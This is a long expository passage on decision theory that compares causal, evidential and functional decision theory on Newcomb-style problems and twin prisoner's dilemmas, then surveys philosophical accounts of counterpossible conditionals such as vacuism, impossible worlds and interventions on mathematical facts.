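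Oesterheld and colleagues give a reason for leaving the rewards of actions not taken undefined. Much work on learning tries to minimize regret, the gap between the best available reward and the one the agent got. Suppose an agent takes one box with probability p, one box is worth 1/4 + p/2, and two boxes are worth p/4 more. An agent that always takes one box earns 3/4 when two boxes would have earned 1, so its regret is 1/4. An agent that always takes both earns only 1/4 but has no regret, so minimizing regret would lead to the policy that earns least.

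However, the theory doesn't solve the problem of weak predictors. Suppose the agent again receives $100 × p on top of the bill it takes, but a predictor now sets p by a method that a fast program can copy. Whenever the agent follows the hypothesis "take the $10 and get $10 + $100 × p", it receives the promised amount. The result that supports taking one box therefore also implies that the agent must earn at least that much on average, which it can do only by taking the $10 in nearly every round. If p follows the agent's behaviour, the agent ends up with about $10 a round and loses the larger reward, just as the exploring agent did.

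When two of these agents play the prisoner's dilemma against each other, they can learn to cooperate even though each cares only about the current round. In the proof, they coordinate so that one tests a promising hypothesis only when the other defects, which is the worst move for the agent doing the testing. The hypothesis "defect and get 3" then yields 1 every time it is tested, so it loses credit. But the theorem allows almost any outcome in which each player averages more than the 1 it could guarantee itself, including patterns very close to constant defection. It doesn't determine which of these outcomes two agents will reach.

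All these results describe the limit of an endless series of choices. An agent that meets a predictor only once, and has no experience of similar cases, can satisfy both conditions and still choose either way.

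## What if the agent's algorithm is treated as a variable in a causal model?

An agent that meets a predictor only once can't learn from experience how the prediction depends on its choice, but it can reason from a model of how the prediction came about. CDT uses such a model. With the twins, however, it changes one machine's move and leaves the other's alone. Timeless decision theory, which Yudkowsky began to describe in 2009, keeps the causal graph and intervenes at a different place. The graph gets a node for the output of the program that both machines run, with arrows to both moves:

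```
             output of the program
              /                 \
    first twin's move     second twin's move
              \                 /
             first twin's payoff
```

To evaluate cooperating, the agent sets the top node to "cooperate" and recomputes everything below it, as in the firing squad example. Both players then cooperate, and the agent's payoff is 2. Setting the node to "defect" makes both players defect, and the payoff is 1. Adding the shared code to CDT's graph did not help because CDT still intervened on the agent's move, which is below the code in the graph.

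The top node in the causal model represents a mathematical fact, like the sum of 6288 and 1048, rather than an event with a date and place. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* describes timeless decision theory as the usual method for counterfactuals, applied to a causal model in which some nodes represent logical facts.

Functional decision theory (FDT) is a more general version of the same idea. It is based on subjunctive dependence, the relation between two things that depend on the output of the same algorithm. Yudkowsky and Soares explain it with calculators. If a scribe in Paris writes down what a calculator displays, her note depends on the calculator causally, which they count as one kind of subjunctive dependence. If humans and aliens build calculators on opposite sides of the universe, neither display affects the other, but both depend on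 the same arithmetic. If a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, their colors are only correlated, because buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the color of the one in Tokyo.

Let P be the agent's probabilities, G its graph, x what it has observed, and V the value of the outcome. The expression do(…) means a causal intervention, and E is the expected value. CDT and FDT then choose as follows:

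$$CDT(P,G,x) = \arg\max_a E(V \mid do(Act = a),\ Obs = x)$$

$$FDT(P,G,x) = \arg\max_a E(V \mid do(FDT(P,G,x) = a))$$

Causal decision theory (CDT) updates on the input x in the ordinary way, then intervenes on a physical act. Functional decision theory (FDT) intervenes on its own procedure's output for x. On the right-hand side of the equation that defines FDT, "FDT(P,G,x)" names a node in the graph, and the agent doesn't need to know that node's value in advance. Quining allows the model to contain a node that refers to the model itself.

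### Setting the node

In Newcomb's problem, the node for the agent's output has arrows to its action and to the prediction, which matches the output 99% of the time. The table compares the resulting scores with CDT's. In the table, q is the probability that the opaque box is full, and p is the probability that the other player cooperates. The table also includes an opponent that copies the agent 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise.

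| Problem | Choice | CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb | One box | $1,000,000 × q | $990,000 |
| Newcomb | Two boxes | $1,000,000 × q + $1,000 | $11,000 |
| Identical twin | Cooperate | 2p | 2 |
| Identical twin | Defect | 2p + 1 | 1 |
| 80% copier | Cooperate | 2p | 1.6 |
| 80% copier | Defect | 2p + 1 | 1.4 |

With these payoffs, FDT cooperates only if the opponent copies the agent more than 75% of the time.

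An FDT agent that works this out will be almost sure that it takes one box, and so that the opaque box is full. This doesn't give it a reason to take both boxes, because it evaluates that choice by setting its output to "two boxes", and in that scenario the opaque box is probably empty. The comparison doesn't depend on how confident the agent is about what it will really do. For the same reason, FDT, like CDT, can correctly evaluate taking the $5 bill even if the program is certain to take the $10.

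EDT gives the same scores as FDT in the table, but the two differ when an act is correlated with something that doesn't depend on the agent's algorithm. The standard example is a gene that makes people want to smoke and also causes cancer, in a world where smoking itself is harmless. In a version from *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, smoking is worth 5 and cancer is worth −100. Cancer develops in 80% of people with the gene and 20% of those without it, and 75% of smokers have the gene, compared with 10% of non-smokers. Under EDT, smoking scores −60 and abstaining scores −26, so an EDT agent abstains. FDT's graph has no arrow from the agent's output to its genes, so smoking scores 5 higher than abstaining, as it does under CDT.

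Yudkowsky and Soares think philosophers should drop this example, because in a population of EDT agents nobody would smoke, and the correlation would disappear. They prefer the blackmail case that Soares and Fallenstein used against EDT. An honest predictor sends a homeowner a letter only if exactly one of two things is true: the house has termites, which would cost $1,000,000, or the owner will respond by paying the predictor $1,000. Once the letter arrives, paying is proof that there are no termites, so an EDT agent pays. An FDT agent refuses, because its output affects whether the letter comes but not whether the house has termites.

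FDT also differs from CDT in a problem called Death in Damascus. Death has perfectly predicted where the agent will be tomorrow and will go there. The agent can stay in Damascus or spend $1,000 to flee to Aleppo, and survival is worth $1,000,000. If r is the probability that Death goes to Damascus, CDT values staying at $1,000,000 × (1 − r) and fleeing at $1,000,000 × r − $1,000. An agent that expects to stay therefore prefers to flee, and vice versa. Under one proposed repair, the agent settles at r = 0.5005, where both options are worth $499,500. Suppose it can then buy, for $1, a truly random coin that Death can't predict. Letting the coin decide would give the agent a real 50% chance of survival, but CDT values this at the same $499,500, minus the coin's price, so the agent declines and dies. An FDT agent expects to die in whichever city it chooses, so it buys the coin. Without the coin,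 it stays in Damascus and saves the $1,000.

### Who draws the graph?

All these scores depend on already having the right graph. Soares and Fallenstein point out that nobody knows a general way to construct such a graph from a description of the world, or to determine how a change to one algorithm's output affects the others.

CDT already needs a graph in which the agent's action is a single node. An FDT agent also has to recognize which physical processes run its algorithm. This is easy if the twins' files are identical. But the other machine's program might be written in a different programming language or deliberately scrambled, and no algorithm can decide in every case whether two programs compute the same function. Finding exact copies also isn't enough for the 80% copier, where the graph needs another node for the random factor that makes the opponent copy or reverse the agent's move.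 People can add this node after reading a description of the problem, but FDT includes no procedure for finding it in the opponent's code.

Even with a node for every algorithm, the agent has to know how the nodes are connected. This is hardest for the programs Dai described that never call the agent's code, and for an opponent who relies on a rough idea of how the agent thinks. According to Arbital, timeless decision theory's graphs may not be able to represent anything more complicated than the same algorithm running in two places.

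An intervention avoids the principle of explosion by deleting whatever fixed the node's value, just as it cut the link between the captain's signal and Bob's shot. But an algorithm's output is fixed by mathematics, which also fixes the output of every other algorithm, so the agent has to decide how much of the mathematics to keep. Schwarz gives an example in *On Functional Decision Theory*, his referee report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper. Suppose FDT chooses B in one problem and B′ in another, and the agent considers what would happen if it chose A in the first. If its choice in the second problem may change too, the agent could choose A in the first because of what a different act would achieve in the second.

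Yudkowsky and Soares would ideally use an operation that takes any logical statement and updates the agent's probabilities to a scenario where that statement is true. They don't know how to define one, so they take the graph as given. They note that Judea Pearl, who developed the causal version, showed how to infer causal structure from observation and experiment. Nobody has shown how to do this for subjunctive dependence, which they call perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT.

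Yudkowsky and Soares can't avoid impossible suppositions by having the agent imagine a different decision function, because the predictor studied the one it has. They concede that FDT's main drawback compared with CDT is the lack of a satisfactory account of counterpossibles, but they consider this a technical problem rather than a philosophical one. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. An FDT agent also needs to answer only a narrow range of questions, such as how a prediction would differ if the agent's output were different, and people answer these fairly well.

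The comparison with mathematicians helps most while the agent doesn't yet know its output. Schwarz points out that when mathematicians suppose something they can refute, they accept whatever follows, including a contradiction. By that standard, if FDT chose two boxes, the opaque box would both be empty and contain a million dollars. He also doubts that an agent's probabilities would stay coherent after such a supposition. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, likewise considers the missing account of counterpossibles a major challenge for FDT, along with FDT's counterintuitive advice.

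### Which algorithm is a machine running?

A deeper objection, from William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), is that there is often no fact about which algorithm a physical system runs. Imagine a foreign calculator that works like ours except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. It may compute the sum and then output the negative. Or people in that country may use the minus sign to mark positive numbers, in which case it runs the same algorithm as ours and only the notation differs. The hardware is the same on both interpretations. MacAskill concludes that whether a predictor runs the agent's algorithm, and therefore what FDT advises, depends on an arbitrary choice of how to read the predictor's symbols.

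This example seems less damaging than he suggests. On either reading, what the foreign calculator displays depends on the sum. A graph can have arrows from the sum to both displays, with a different equation for each. Similarly, an opponent that always does the opposite of what the agent does still depends on the agent's algorithm. An agent using FDT needs to know what depends on its output, and a system can depend on that output without running the same algorithm.

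MacAskill expects the same trouble for any account of dependence, and he gives a stronger example. Most accounts of physical computation match the states of a physical system to the steps of an algorithm. On these accounts, very many systems run very many algorithms unless there is a limit on which matches count. Some part of the US economy might match FDT's algorithm. An agent choosing between boxes would then have to suppose that a different choice would change the economy. To exclude such cases, a defender of FDT has to say which matches count, and Yudkowsky and Soares offer no rule for this.

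Demski's view that counterfactuals are subjective, like probabilities, suggests another response. An agent can use the graph it finds most plausible, and no sensible agent would include the accidental match with the economy. But FDT alone then determines much less about what an agent should do. Two agents with the same evidence could draw different graphs of Newcomb's problem, and one of them could take both boxes while following FDT perfectly.

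Many predictors wouldn't run anything like the agent's algorithm. MacAskill imagines one who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. FDT would presumably treat this as a mere correlation and take both boxes. MacAskill reports that Demski suggested accepting this result. MacAskill thinks this gives up much of FDT's appeal, because the intuition in favour of one box never seemed to depend on the predictor's method. Still, accepting the result seems reasonable, because an English agent doesn't become Scottish by taking one box. In that respect, the case looks more like the smoking gene than like the twins.

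FDT treats predictions differently from mere correlations, so its advice can also change suddenly. Suppose a physical condition makes people take one box and also mechanically causes the opaque box to be full. FDT takes both boxes. If a person instead checks for the condition and fills the opaque box when she expects the agent to take only that one, FDT presumably takes one box. MacAskill imagines replacing her with simpler and simpler predictors. At some point a tiny physical change must reverse FDT's advice, which he finds implausible.

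An agent could handle borderline cases by assigning probabilities to several causal graphs. If the prediction depends on the agent's output, taking one box instead of two gains $979,000 on average, and if it doesn't, taking one box loses $1,000. The agent should take one box if it gives the dependence a probability above about 0.1%. As that probability falls, the expected values change smoothly and only the final choice changes abruptly, as in any theory that compares expected values. This approach only helps if there is a fact for the agent to be uncertain about, and MacAskill suspects that in such cases there isn't one.

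### Choosing after seeing the prediction

FDT's advice is strangest when the agent can already see what was predicted. In a version of Newcomb's problem that Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Gary Drescher, both boxes are transparent. The predictor adds the million only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind when it sees both boxes full. Suppose the agent does see both full. CDT and EDT compare $1,001,000 with $1,000,000 and take both. FDT intervenes on its output for the input "both boxes full":

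1. If that output is "one box", the predictor foresees it 99% of the time and the agent gets $1,000,000. Otherwise the agent sees an empty box and takes the $1,000. The average is $990,010.
2. If the output is "two boxes", the agent gets $1,001,000 in 1% of cases and $1,000 in the rest, for an average of $11,000.

An FDT agent therefore leaves the $1,000, even though it can see the million. It evaluates a choice partly by how that choice affects whether it would be in this situation at all.

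MacAskill describes a higher-stakes case called Bomb, in which an agent must either take the left box for free or pay $100 to take the right box. A predictor put a bomb in the left box if she predicted that the agent would take the right box. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and she has told the agent in a note that the bomb is there. Under FDT, the agent takes the left box and burns to death. By FDT's calculation, an agent that would take the left box saves $100 in nearly every case and dies in one case in 10²⁴, so paying is better only if the agent's life is worth more than $10²⁶. MacAskill thinks an agent that knows the result of each option should take the best one.

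Schwarz makes a similar objection using a blackmailer who demands $1 to keep a ruinous secret. An FDT agent refuses to pay, because blackmailers tend to leave people alone if they expect a refusal. Schwarz asks how that can matter to someone already being blackmailed. A commenter replied that FDT agents rarely end up in this position, so they still do better on average. Schwarz accepts that selfish FDT agents often do better across a population, but he prefers to judge theories by their results in each decision problem, however the problem came about. He admits he can't prove that this test is right.

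Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to "fair" problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how it behaves in the problem. They know of no fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival theory, but they have no formal definition of fairness. Schwarz doubts that a neutral definition exists. A causal theorist can say that Newcomb's problem is unfair too, because the payoff depends on the contents of a box that the agent can't affect.

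Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the charge that FDT agents think they can control mathematics or the past by arguing that CDT has the same difficulty. A deterministic CDT agent will also take only one action, but must imagine taking others. Schwarz denies that ordinary versions of CDT involve anything impossible. He says that when a CDT agent considers taking one box, it considers a situation in which its decision function outputs "one box". His reply works for a single agent facing a fallible predictor, but not for the identical twins, where CDT still includes outcomes in which the same function gives two different outputs.

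Schwarz also describes a case, Procreation, in which FDT agents seem to do badly on any measure. A man is deciding whether to have a child, which would make him miserable, and he thinks his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. Suppose, for illustration, that he is 90% sure of this, and that a childless life is worth 10 to him, a life with a child 2, and never existing 0. If FDT's output were "no child", he would probably never have been born, so that choice scores 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1. Having a child scores 2. If he follows FDT, he therefore has the child and gets 2, when he could have had 10. The commenter argued that if every ancestor had certainly followed FDT, the case would require an infinite line of fathers and so be impossible. Schwarz replied that he meant the uncertain version, and that he could see no statistical sense in which FDT does better there.

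### A contest between populations

*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* tests FDT with computer simulations in which successful agents multiply. In the main simulation, 10,000 agents play one-shot prisoner's dilemmas in random pairs. Each player gets 7 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets 1. A third of the agents always defect, as CDT would, a third always cooperate, and a third follow FDT. Before each game, each player gets a signal that correctly identifies the other's type 90% of the time.

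FDT agents cooperate when the signal indicates another FDT agent, and defect otherwise. In the first generation they average 6.8 per game, compared with 6.1 for defectors and 3.1 for cooperators. After every 100 rounds, the program copies 1% of the agents, favouring high scorers, removes 1%, favouring low scorers, and randomly changes the type of 0.1%. FDT comes to dominate the population, even when defectors start out far more numerous, though in that case the ratio stays at about nine to one in favour of defectors if there is no mutation. If the signal is right 60% of the time or less, FDT agents never find cooperation worthwhile and have no advantage over defectors.

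The simulation shows that FDT can do well, but the program tells FDT agents that other FDT agents with the same signal will make the same choice, which is the hardest information to obtain. The signal also reveals an agent's type rather than its move, so an agent that played exactly as FDT does but looked like a defector would meet more defection. This makes the contest unfair by Yudkowsky and Soares's own standard. A second simulation, of the Newcomb problem with transparent boxes, avoids this objection because the predictor anticipates the agent's action. With prizes of 10,000 and 1,000 and a predictor that is right 99% of the time, FDT agents average 9,910 and CDT agents 1,100, and FDT quickly takes over. As with the original Newcomb's problem, this success doesn't settle the dispute with causal theorists.

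Schwarz argues that evolution could produce cooperation without FDT by changing what agents want. Suppose each twin in the earlier payoff table cares about the other's payoff as much as its own. If the other twin cooperates, cooperating is worth 4 and defecting 3. If the other defects, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting 2. A twin that follows CDT therefore cooperates whatever the other does. Schwarz would design an agent to succeed in a world like ours by making it follow CDT and care about others. The agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, which Schwarz accepts because he thinks such situations practically never arise.

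## Can a statement about an impossible case be true or false in a useful way?

FDT has an agent suppose that its program gives an output that mathematics rules out, and takes the graph of what would follow as given. Philosophers have asked more generally whether a counterpossible can ever be false. The answer matters in practice to an agent. Suppose that in the twin prisoner's dilemma, the program that both machines run in fact defects. The agent needs to know what the program would have received if it had output C (cooperate). The statement "if this program had output C, it would have got 2" is useful only if "if this program had output C, it would have got 0" isn't equally true.

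### Every member of an empty set

Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed the standard account of counterfactuals in the late 1960s and early 1970s. It relies on possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. "If A were so, B would be" is true when B holds in all the nearest worlds where A holds, meaning those otherwise most like ours. *Williamson on Counterpossibles* (Berto, French and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with the sentence "If it hadn't snowed last night, then John's train wouldn't have been late". The sentence is true if John's train is on time in all the nearest worlds without snow last night.

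If A is impossible, there are no worlds where A is true, so B trivially holds in all of them. Every counterpossible is therefore true, whatever its then-clause. On this account, it is true that if the program had output C, it would have got 2, but also that it would have got 0 and that it would have got a million. The material conditional had the same defect for every false if-clause. This account has it only for impossible ones, but those include every output the program doesn't give. Lewis was untroubled. Kocurek and Jerzak's *Counterlogicals as Counterconventionals* quotes his suggestion to answer with a shrug: "If that were so, anything you like would be true!"

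Philosophers call this view vacuism. The usual examples against it are pairs of opposite statements about the same impossible case, both of which vacuism counts as true. Thomas Hobbes thought he had squared the circle, which means constructing a square with the same area as a given circle using only a straightedge and compass. Mathematicians later proved that this is impossible. Daniel Nolan asked whether sick children in the mountains of South America would have cared if Hobbes had secretly succeeded. Surely not, since they would never have heard of it. But under vacuism, it is true both that they would have cared and that they would not have. *Counterparts and Counterpossibles; Impossibility without Impossible Worlds* has an example from chemistry. Water is essentially H₂O, so under vacuism it is true both that ice would still form if water had a different molecular structure and that it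 would not.

In computability theory, we can use proofs to tell true statements about impossible cases from false ones. A problem is decidable if some program correctly answers yes or no in every case. No program can decide the halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops. No program can decide whether a sentence of standard logic is valid, meaning true however one interprets its non-logical words, either. Still, if the halting problem were decidable, validity would be too. We could write a program that searches for a proof of the sentence and stops when it finds one, then ask whether that program stops. But a method for the halting problem would not be enough to decide which statements of arithmetic are true. "If the halting problem were decidable, arithmetical truth would be decidable" therefore looks false, even though it starts from the same impossible assumption.

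A vacuist can answer that the mathematics here involves no impossible supposition. The theorems are about what a program could do if it received correct answers from a halting oracle, and mathematicians have defined exactly how those answers enter the calculation. This reading of the theorems seems right, but it also explains why people call one conditional true and the other false, and vacuism doesn't explain that. For an agent's decision, nobody has defined where a different output should enter a world that already contains the agent's program.

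### What vacuism has going for it

Timothy Williamson, who is not the Williamson who writes with Sandgren, defends vacuism partly because it allows a strong and simple logic. He thinks it counts against a rival theory if the theory gives up elementary rules for counterfactuals. Berto and colleagues take him to have rules like these in mind:

- Reflexivity: if A were so, A would be so.
- Closure: if certain things would be so, then whatever follows logically from them would be so too.

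Together with classical logic, these rules lead back to the principle of explosion. If 2 were both equal and not equal to 3, then by reflexivity it would be both equal and not equal to 3. Anything follows from that, so by closure it would be both raining and not raining. Anyone who finds this conclusion false has to give up one of the two rules or classical logic. Berto and colleagues give up closure, but only for impossible suppositions. They point out that ordinary counterfactual reasoning loses nothing, since we can recover each of the old inferences by adding the premise that its if-clause is possible. This is a good reply for everyday cases, such as late trains, but an agent asking what would follow if its program had output C can't add that premise, so it has to do without closure.

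Mathematical practice also gives vacuism some support. Schwarz cites the proof that there is no largest prime. If there were one, the product of all the primes plus 1 would not be divisible by any prime, so it would itself be prime, and larger than the largest. Mathematicians accept every step, including the last. But Huang and Wen (2026), in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic*, count proofs by contradiction against vacuism, because vacuism can't distinguish a substantive supposition from an absurd one. Both sides seem to describe something real about these proofs. A mathematician will accept any consequence that has been derived, but will object to a step that doesn't follow from the ones before it, even if its conclusion follows trivially from the contradiction ten lines later.

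Williamson also has an argument about names. Hesperus and Phosphorus, the evening star and the morning star, are both Venus. Berto and colleagues accept "if Hesperus had not been Phosphorus, Hesperus would not have been Phosphorus" but reject "if Hesperus had not been Phosphorus, Phosphorus would not have been Phosphorus". So they can't let us replace a name inside a counterfactual with another name for the same thing. Williamson replies that such replacements fail only in statements about how people represent things, such as "Alice believes that...", and that counterfactuals aren't of this kind. His critics say the replacements can fail in other statements too.

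This dispute affects reasoning about programs as well as about Venus. In the twin dilemma, "my program" and "the twin's program" name the same function. If the agent may swap these names, then supposing that its own program outputs C amounts to supposing that the twin's does, which is what FDT needs. But the program actually outputs D, so "my program's output" and "D" also name the same thing. Swapping those turns "if my program's output had been C" into "if D had been C", which doesn't help the agent choose. FDT must therefore allow some swaps and not others, and neither accepting nor rejecting Williamson's rule determines which.

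Vacuists also have pragmatic explanations of why some counterpossibles sound false, based on how people use the sentences rather than whether they are true. Kocurek and Jerzak mention Barbara Vetter's intermediate view, on which counterpossibles are trivially true unless we read them epistemically, as claims about what we would conclude if we learned that the if-clause was true. An agent that used the epistemic reading would be back to something like EDT's conditional probabilities. Even if vacuism is correct about English, an agent still has to rank its options. It could use some relation between outputs and payoffs other than the one English expresses with "if", but it would have to specify that relation.

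### Worlds that break the rules

The most direct way to make some counterpossibles false is to keep the standard account and add impossible worlds. Nolan developed such an approach, and Berto and colleagues give a simple version. The truth of a complex sentence at a possible world depends on its parts in the usual way, but at an impossible world the model directly specifies which sentences are true. Those sentences can include both a sentence and its negation, or "A and B" without A.

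"If Hobbes had secretly squared the circle, the sick children would have cared" is false if, in one of the nearest impossible worlds where he secretly succeeds, it is not true that the sick children cared. The rest of the account stays the same. Many versions add that every possible world is nearer than any impossible one, so suppositions about trains and snow never lead to impossible worlds. Nolan named this the Strangeness of Impossibility Condition, though according to Berto and colleagues he rejects it.

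With the program, the worlds are easy to supply. These are some of the ones where it outputs C:

| Impossible world | What it gives up | First machine's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both machines output C | The program's actual output | 2 |
| The first outputs C, the second outputs D | Machines running the same program give the same output | 0 |
| Both machines output C and also D | No statement is both true and false | Not settled |

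If the world in the top row is nearest, cooperating would have given the program 2, which is better than the 1 it gets by defecting. If the middle row is nearest, cooperating would have given it 0. The strangeness condition doesn't help, because all three worlds are impossible. One could argue that the middle row is nearest because it leaves the second machine as it is, or that the top row is nearest because it keeps the connection between a program and the machines that run it. This is the same dispute that CDT and FDT have over what depends on the choice, restated in terms of nearness.

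### A variable for a fact that could not be otherwise

Kocurek identifies another group of accounts, which extend causal models to facts that hold necessarily. These accounts use grounding, the relation in which one fact holds because of another without being caused by it. For example, a set exists because its members do. In such a model, a mathematical fact can have its own node, and we can intervene on that node as Pearl does on a rifleman.

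Some North American cicadas emerge from the ground every 13 years. According to one hypothesis, they benefit because 13 is prime. If a predator that peaks every 2 years coincides with a 12-year brood once, it will meet that brood at every later emergence, but it will meet a 13-year brood only at every other emergence. We can ask what would happen to the 13-year cicadas if 13 were divisible by 2, even though that is impossible.

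1. The model has three variables: whether 2 divides 13, how often the predator meets the 13-year brood, and how well the brood survives. An arrow runs from each to the next.
2. Set the first variable to "2 divides 13", and delete whatever arithmetic made it false.
3. Recompute the others. The predator now meets the brood every time, so the brood loses its advantage over one that emerges every 12 years.

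In the model, "if 13 had been divisible by 2, this predator would have met the brood more often" is true, and "if 13 had been divisible by 2, the cicadas would have been purple" is false because no arrow leads from divisibility to colour. The model leaves out nearly all of arithmetic, so no contradiction appears. If it also included the facts that 13 is one more than 12 and that adding 1 to an even number gives an odd one, someone would have to decide which of these facts to change.

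FDT's graph for the twins, which gives a payoff of 2 for C, is a model of this kind. If the graph had a separate node for each machine's output and no shared node above them, changing the first machine's output to C would leave the second at D, and the payoff would be 0. Whether the counterpossible is true therefore depends on the graph's arrows instead of on which impossible worlds are nearest. Arrows are easier to inspect than a ranking of worlds, and an agent can calculate with them, but the modeller has to supply them before the counterpossible has a truth value.

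### Changing what the words mean

Kocurek and Jerzak begin with an objection from W. V. Quine. People in a town where "and" meant what we mean by "or" would deny that "it is raining and cold" implies "it is cold", but they wouldn't disagree with us about logic. Quine thought that anyone who rejects a law of logic has likewise only changed what the words mean. If so, someone who imagines a true contradiction is only imagining different meanings for "and" and "not".

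Kocurek and Jerzak accept much of this objection and build a theory on it. Their main example is Pluto, which lost its status as a planet in 2006, when the International Astronomical Union redefined the word. Consider "if Pluto were a planet, Ceres, Eris and many other objects would be planets too". This is false if we keep the current definition and imagine Pluto with a different orbit, because the other objects' orbits would be the same. It is true if we keep the solar system as it is and imagine a looser definition, and it was a good reason for the 2006 redefinition. Someone arguing with the Union would naturally mean it in the second way.

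They treat suppositions about logic in the same way. The Liar is the sentence "This sentence is not true." It seems false that the moon would be made of green cheese if the Liar were both true and not true. On their account this claim is false, because we evaluate it using meanings of "and" and "not" on which a contradiction doesn't imply everything. If we add that "and" and "not" have their classical meanings, they find the claim hard to deny. So vacuists are right unless the meanings shift, in which case their critics are right.

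In the formal account, a sentence is true or false relative to a possible world and an interpretation of its words, including logical words such as "not". A counterfactual can change the world, the interpretation, or both. For simple sentences without quantifiers, this provably makes the same inferences valid as impossible worlds do. The advantage is that a sentence's truth still depends systematically on its parts, whereas an impossible world comes with an arbitrary list of true sentences.

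They suggest that the approach extends beyond logic to other counterpossibles, but it allows too many reinterpretations when applied to the program. If "C" means defecting, then "this program outputs C" is true, nothing in the world has changed, and the payoff is 1. That reinterpretation is legitimate, but it gives the program no information about cooperating. A more helpful one makes "this program" refer to a different program that does cooperate. The payoff is then 2 in a possible world where both machines run that program, and 0 in one where only the first machine does. Each of these worlds is coherent, unlike those in the table of impossible worlds, but the agent faces much the same choice between them.

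### How much reasoning survives?

An agent that accepts an impossible supposition still has to reason from it, which can be awkward, as a question Daniel Cohen posed in 1990 shows. Modus ponens lets us infer Q from "if P then Q" and P. Modus tollens lets us infer "not P" from "if P then Q" and "not Q". Suppose that modus ponens failed, and that its failure implied that modus tollens also failed. Would modus tollens then fail? To answer yes, we seem to need modus ponens, the rule we have supposed to fail. But answering no seems to give a counterexample to a rule that is in fact valid. Kocurek and Jerzak think one could answer either way.

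Impossible worlds with no rules at all are an extreme response, because they treat every impossible supposition as if it were a contradiction. Huang and Wen object that people continue to reason quite normally about many impossible cases. Gold necessarily has atomic number 79, but "if gold had atomic number 50, gold would still be a metal" seems true, and the reasoning behind it uses ordinary logic. They therefore sort suppositions into three layers:

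| Supposition | Example | What still holds under it |
|---|---|---|
| Possible | I missed the bus | Classical logic, and necessary truths such as "water is H₂O" |
| Metaphysically impossible but logically consistent | Water is XYZ, a different substance | Classical logic, but not every necessary truth |
| Logically impossible | Hobbes squared the circle | The supposition itself, and no general rule for drawing conclusions from it |

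The Hobbes example suggests that "this program outputs C" belongs to the bottom layer, since both impossibilities are mathematical. If so, the agent can hardly reason at all. A world in that layer can make "A and B" true without making B true, so from "if this program had output C, both machines would have cooperated and the payoff would have been 2", the agent couldn't even conclude that the payoff would have been 2.

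The middle layer looks more promising. Suppose we count the axioms of arithmetic as necessary truths about numbers and not as part of logic. The agent can then keep using classical logic when it supposes that the program outputs C. But there is a proof from those axioms that the program doesn't output C, so in any world where classical logic holds and the program does output C, at least one axiom used in the proof is false. The agent would have to know which axioms are false and what else depends on them. If a false axiom governs addition, the payoffs may no longer have their usual sums.

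Huang and Wen also worry that their basic system allows vacuism, because a supposition can have no nearest worlds, and any conditional that begins with it is then trivially true. A stronger version requires every supposition, even a contradiction, to have at least one nearest world. They say that this version can make "if Hobbes had squared the circle, sick children in Afghanistan would have been cured" false, but it doesn't guarantee that. An impossible world may make every sentence true, and if the only nearest world is like that, the requirement is met and the conditional is true. The requirement removes one way for a counterpossible to be trivially true, but the result still depends on which worlds are nearest.

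Demski's coherence condition requires that if A is true, and B would be true if A were, then B is true. Berto and colleagues validate this inference by adding the condition that a world where A is true counts as one of its own nearest A-worlds. Kocurek and Jerzak leave the condition optional because some philosophers dispute it, and Huang and Wen don't include it among theirs. The condition places no limit on what the agent believes about C, since the program never outputs C.

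### Probabilities that add up to two

An agent that maximizes expected utility needs probabilities under an impossible supposition, as well as counterpossibles that are true or false. Schwarz doubts that these numbers would still be probabilities. Let A be "this program outputs C", and let P* be the agent's probabilities once it supposes A.

1. The agent is supposing A, so P*(A) = 1.
2. It presumably remains certain of elementary arithmetic. If it were no longer sure whether 0 = 1, it could hardly calculate anything.
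3. Arithmetic implies that the program doesn't output C. Whatever follows from certainties must be certain, so P*(not A) = 1.
4. But the probabilities of A and "not A" have to add up to 1, and here they add up to 2.

This could affect a decision. Suppose the agent uses both figures, giving probability 1 to the payoff of 2 from mutual cooperation and to the payoff of 1 from mutual defection. Its expected payoff is then 3, which is more than either outcome would bring. Schwarz's own concern is with the theory's foundations. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that a theorem by James Joyce can be adapted to FDT. The theorem derives CDT's way of calculating expected utility from simpler requirements on preferences and beliefs, but it assumes that an agent's probabilities remain coherent when the agent supposes something.

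Kocurek answers that the objection uses the word "not" in two senses. A theorist who states the rules of probability means classical negation. Write −A for this, so that −A is true at a world exactly when A isn't. The agent has its own word, written ¬A, and at an impossible world A and ¬A may both be true. Suppose the agent is certain of "A and ¬A". Then:

$$P^*(A) = 1, \qquad P^*(\neg A) = 1, \qquad P^*(-A) = 0$$

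The probabilities of A and −A add up to 1, as the rules of probability require. The agent's ¬A is just another sentence, so its probability needn't be 1 minus that of A. The same distinction helps to describe an intuitionist, a logician who doesn't accept that every statement is either true or false. An intuitionist may give "A or ¬A" a probability below 1, while "A or −A" in the theorist's sense always gets 1.

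This answers the charge of incoherence, because the probabilities are assigned to worlds, each world counts once, and the total is 1 however strange the worlds are. But expected utility also needs a value for each world. If "the payoff is 2" and "the payoff is 1" are both true in the same world, the agent still doesn't know what that world is worth. A causal model avoids this difficulty, because each variable takes a single value and the axioms that would contradict the supposition aren't among the variables. But such a model leaves out most of what the agent knows about arithmetic.

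### Finding the near case

A semantics defines when a counterpossible is true, once we have a ranking of worlds, a graph or a set of acceptable reinterpretations. Huang and Wen prove that both of their systems are decidable, so a program could check whether any inference in their language is valid. But a valid inference holds however the near worlds are chosen. The agent needs to know whether the payoff would have been 2 or 0, and that depends on which worlds are chosen.

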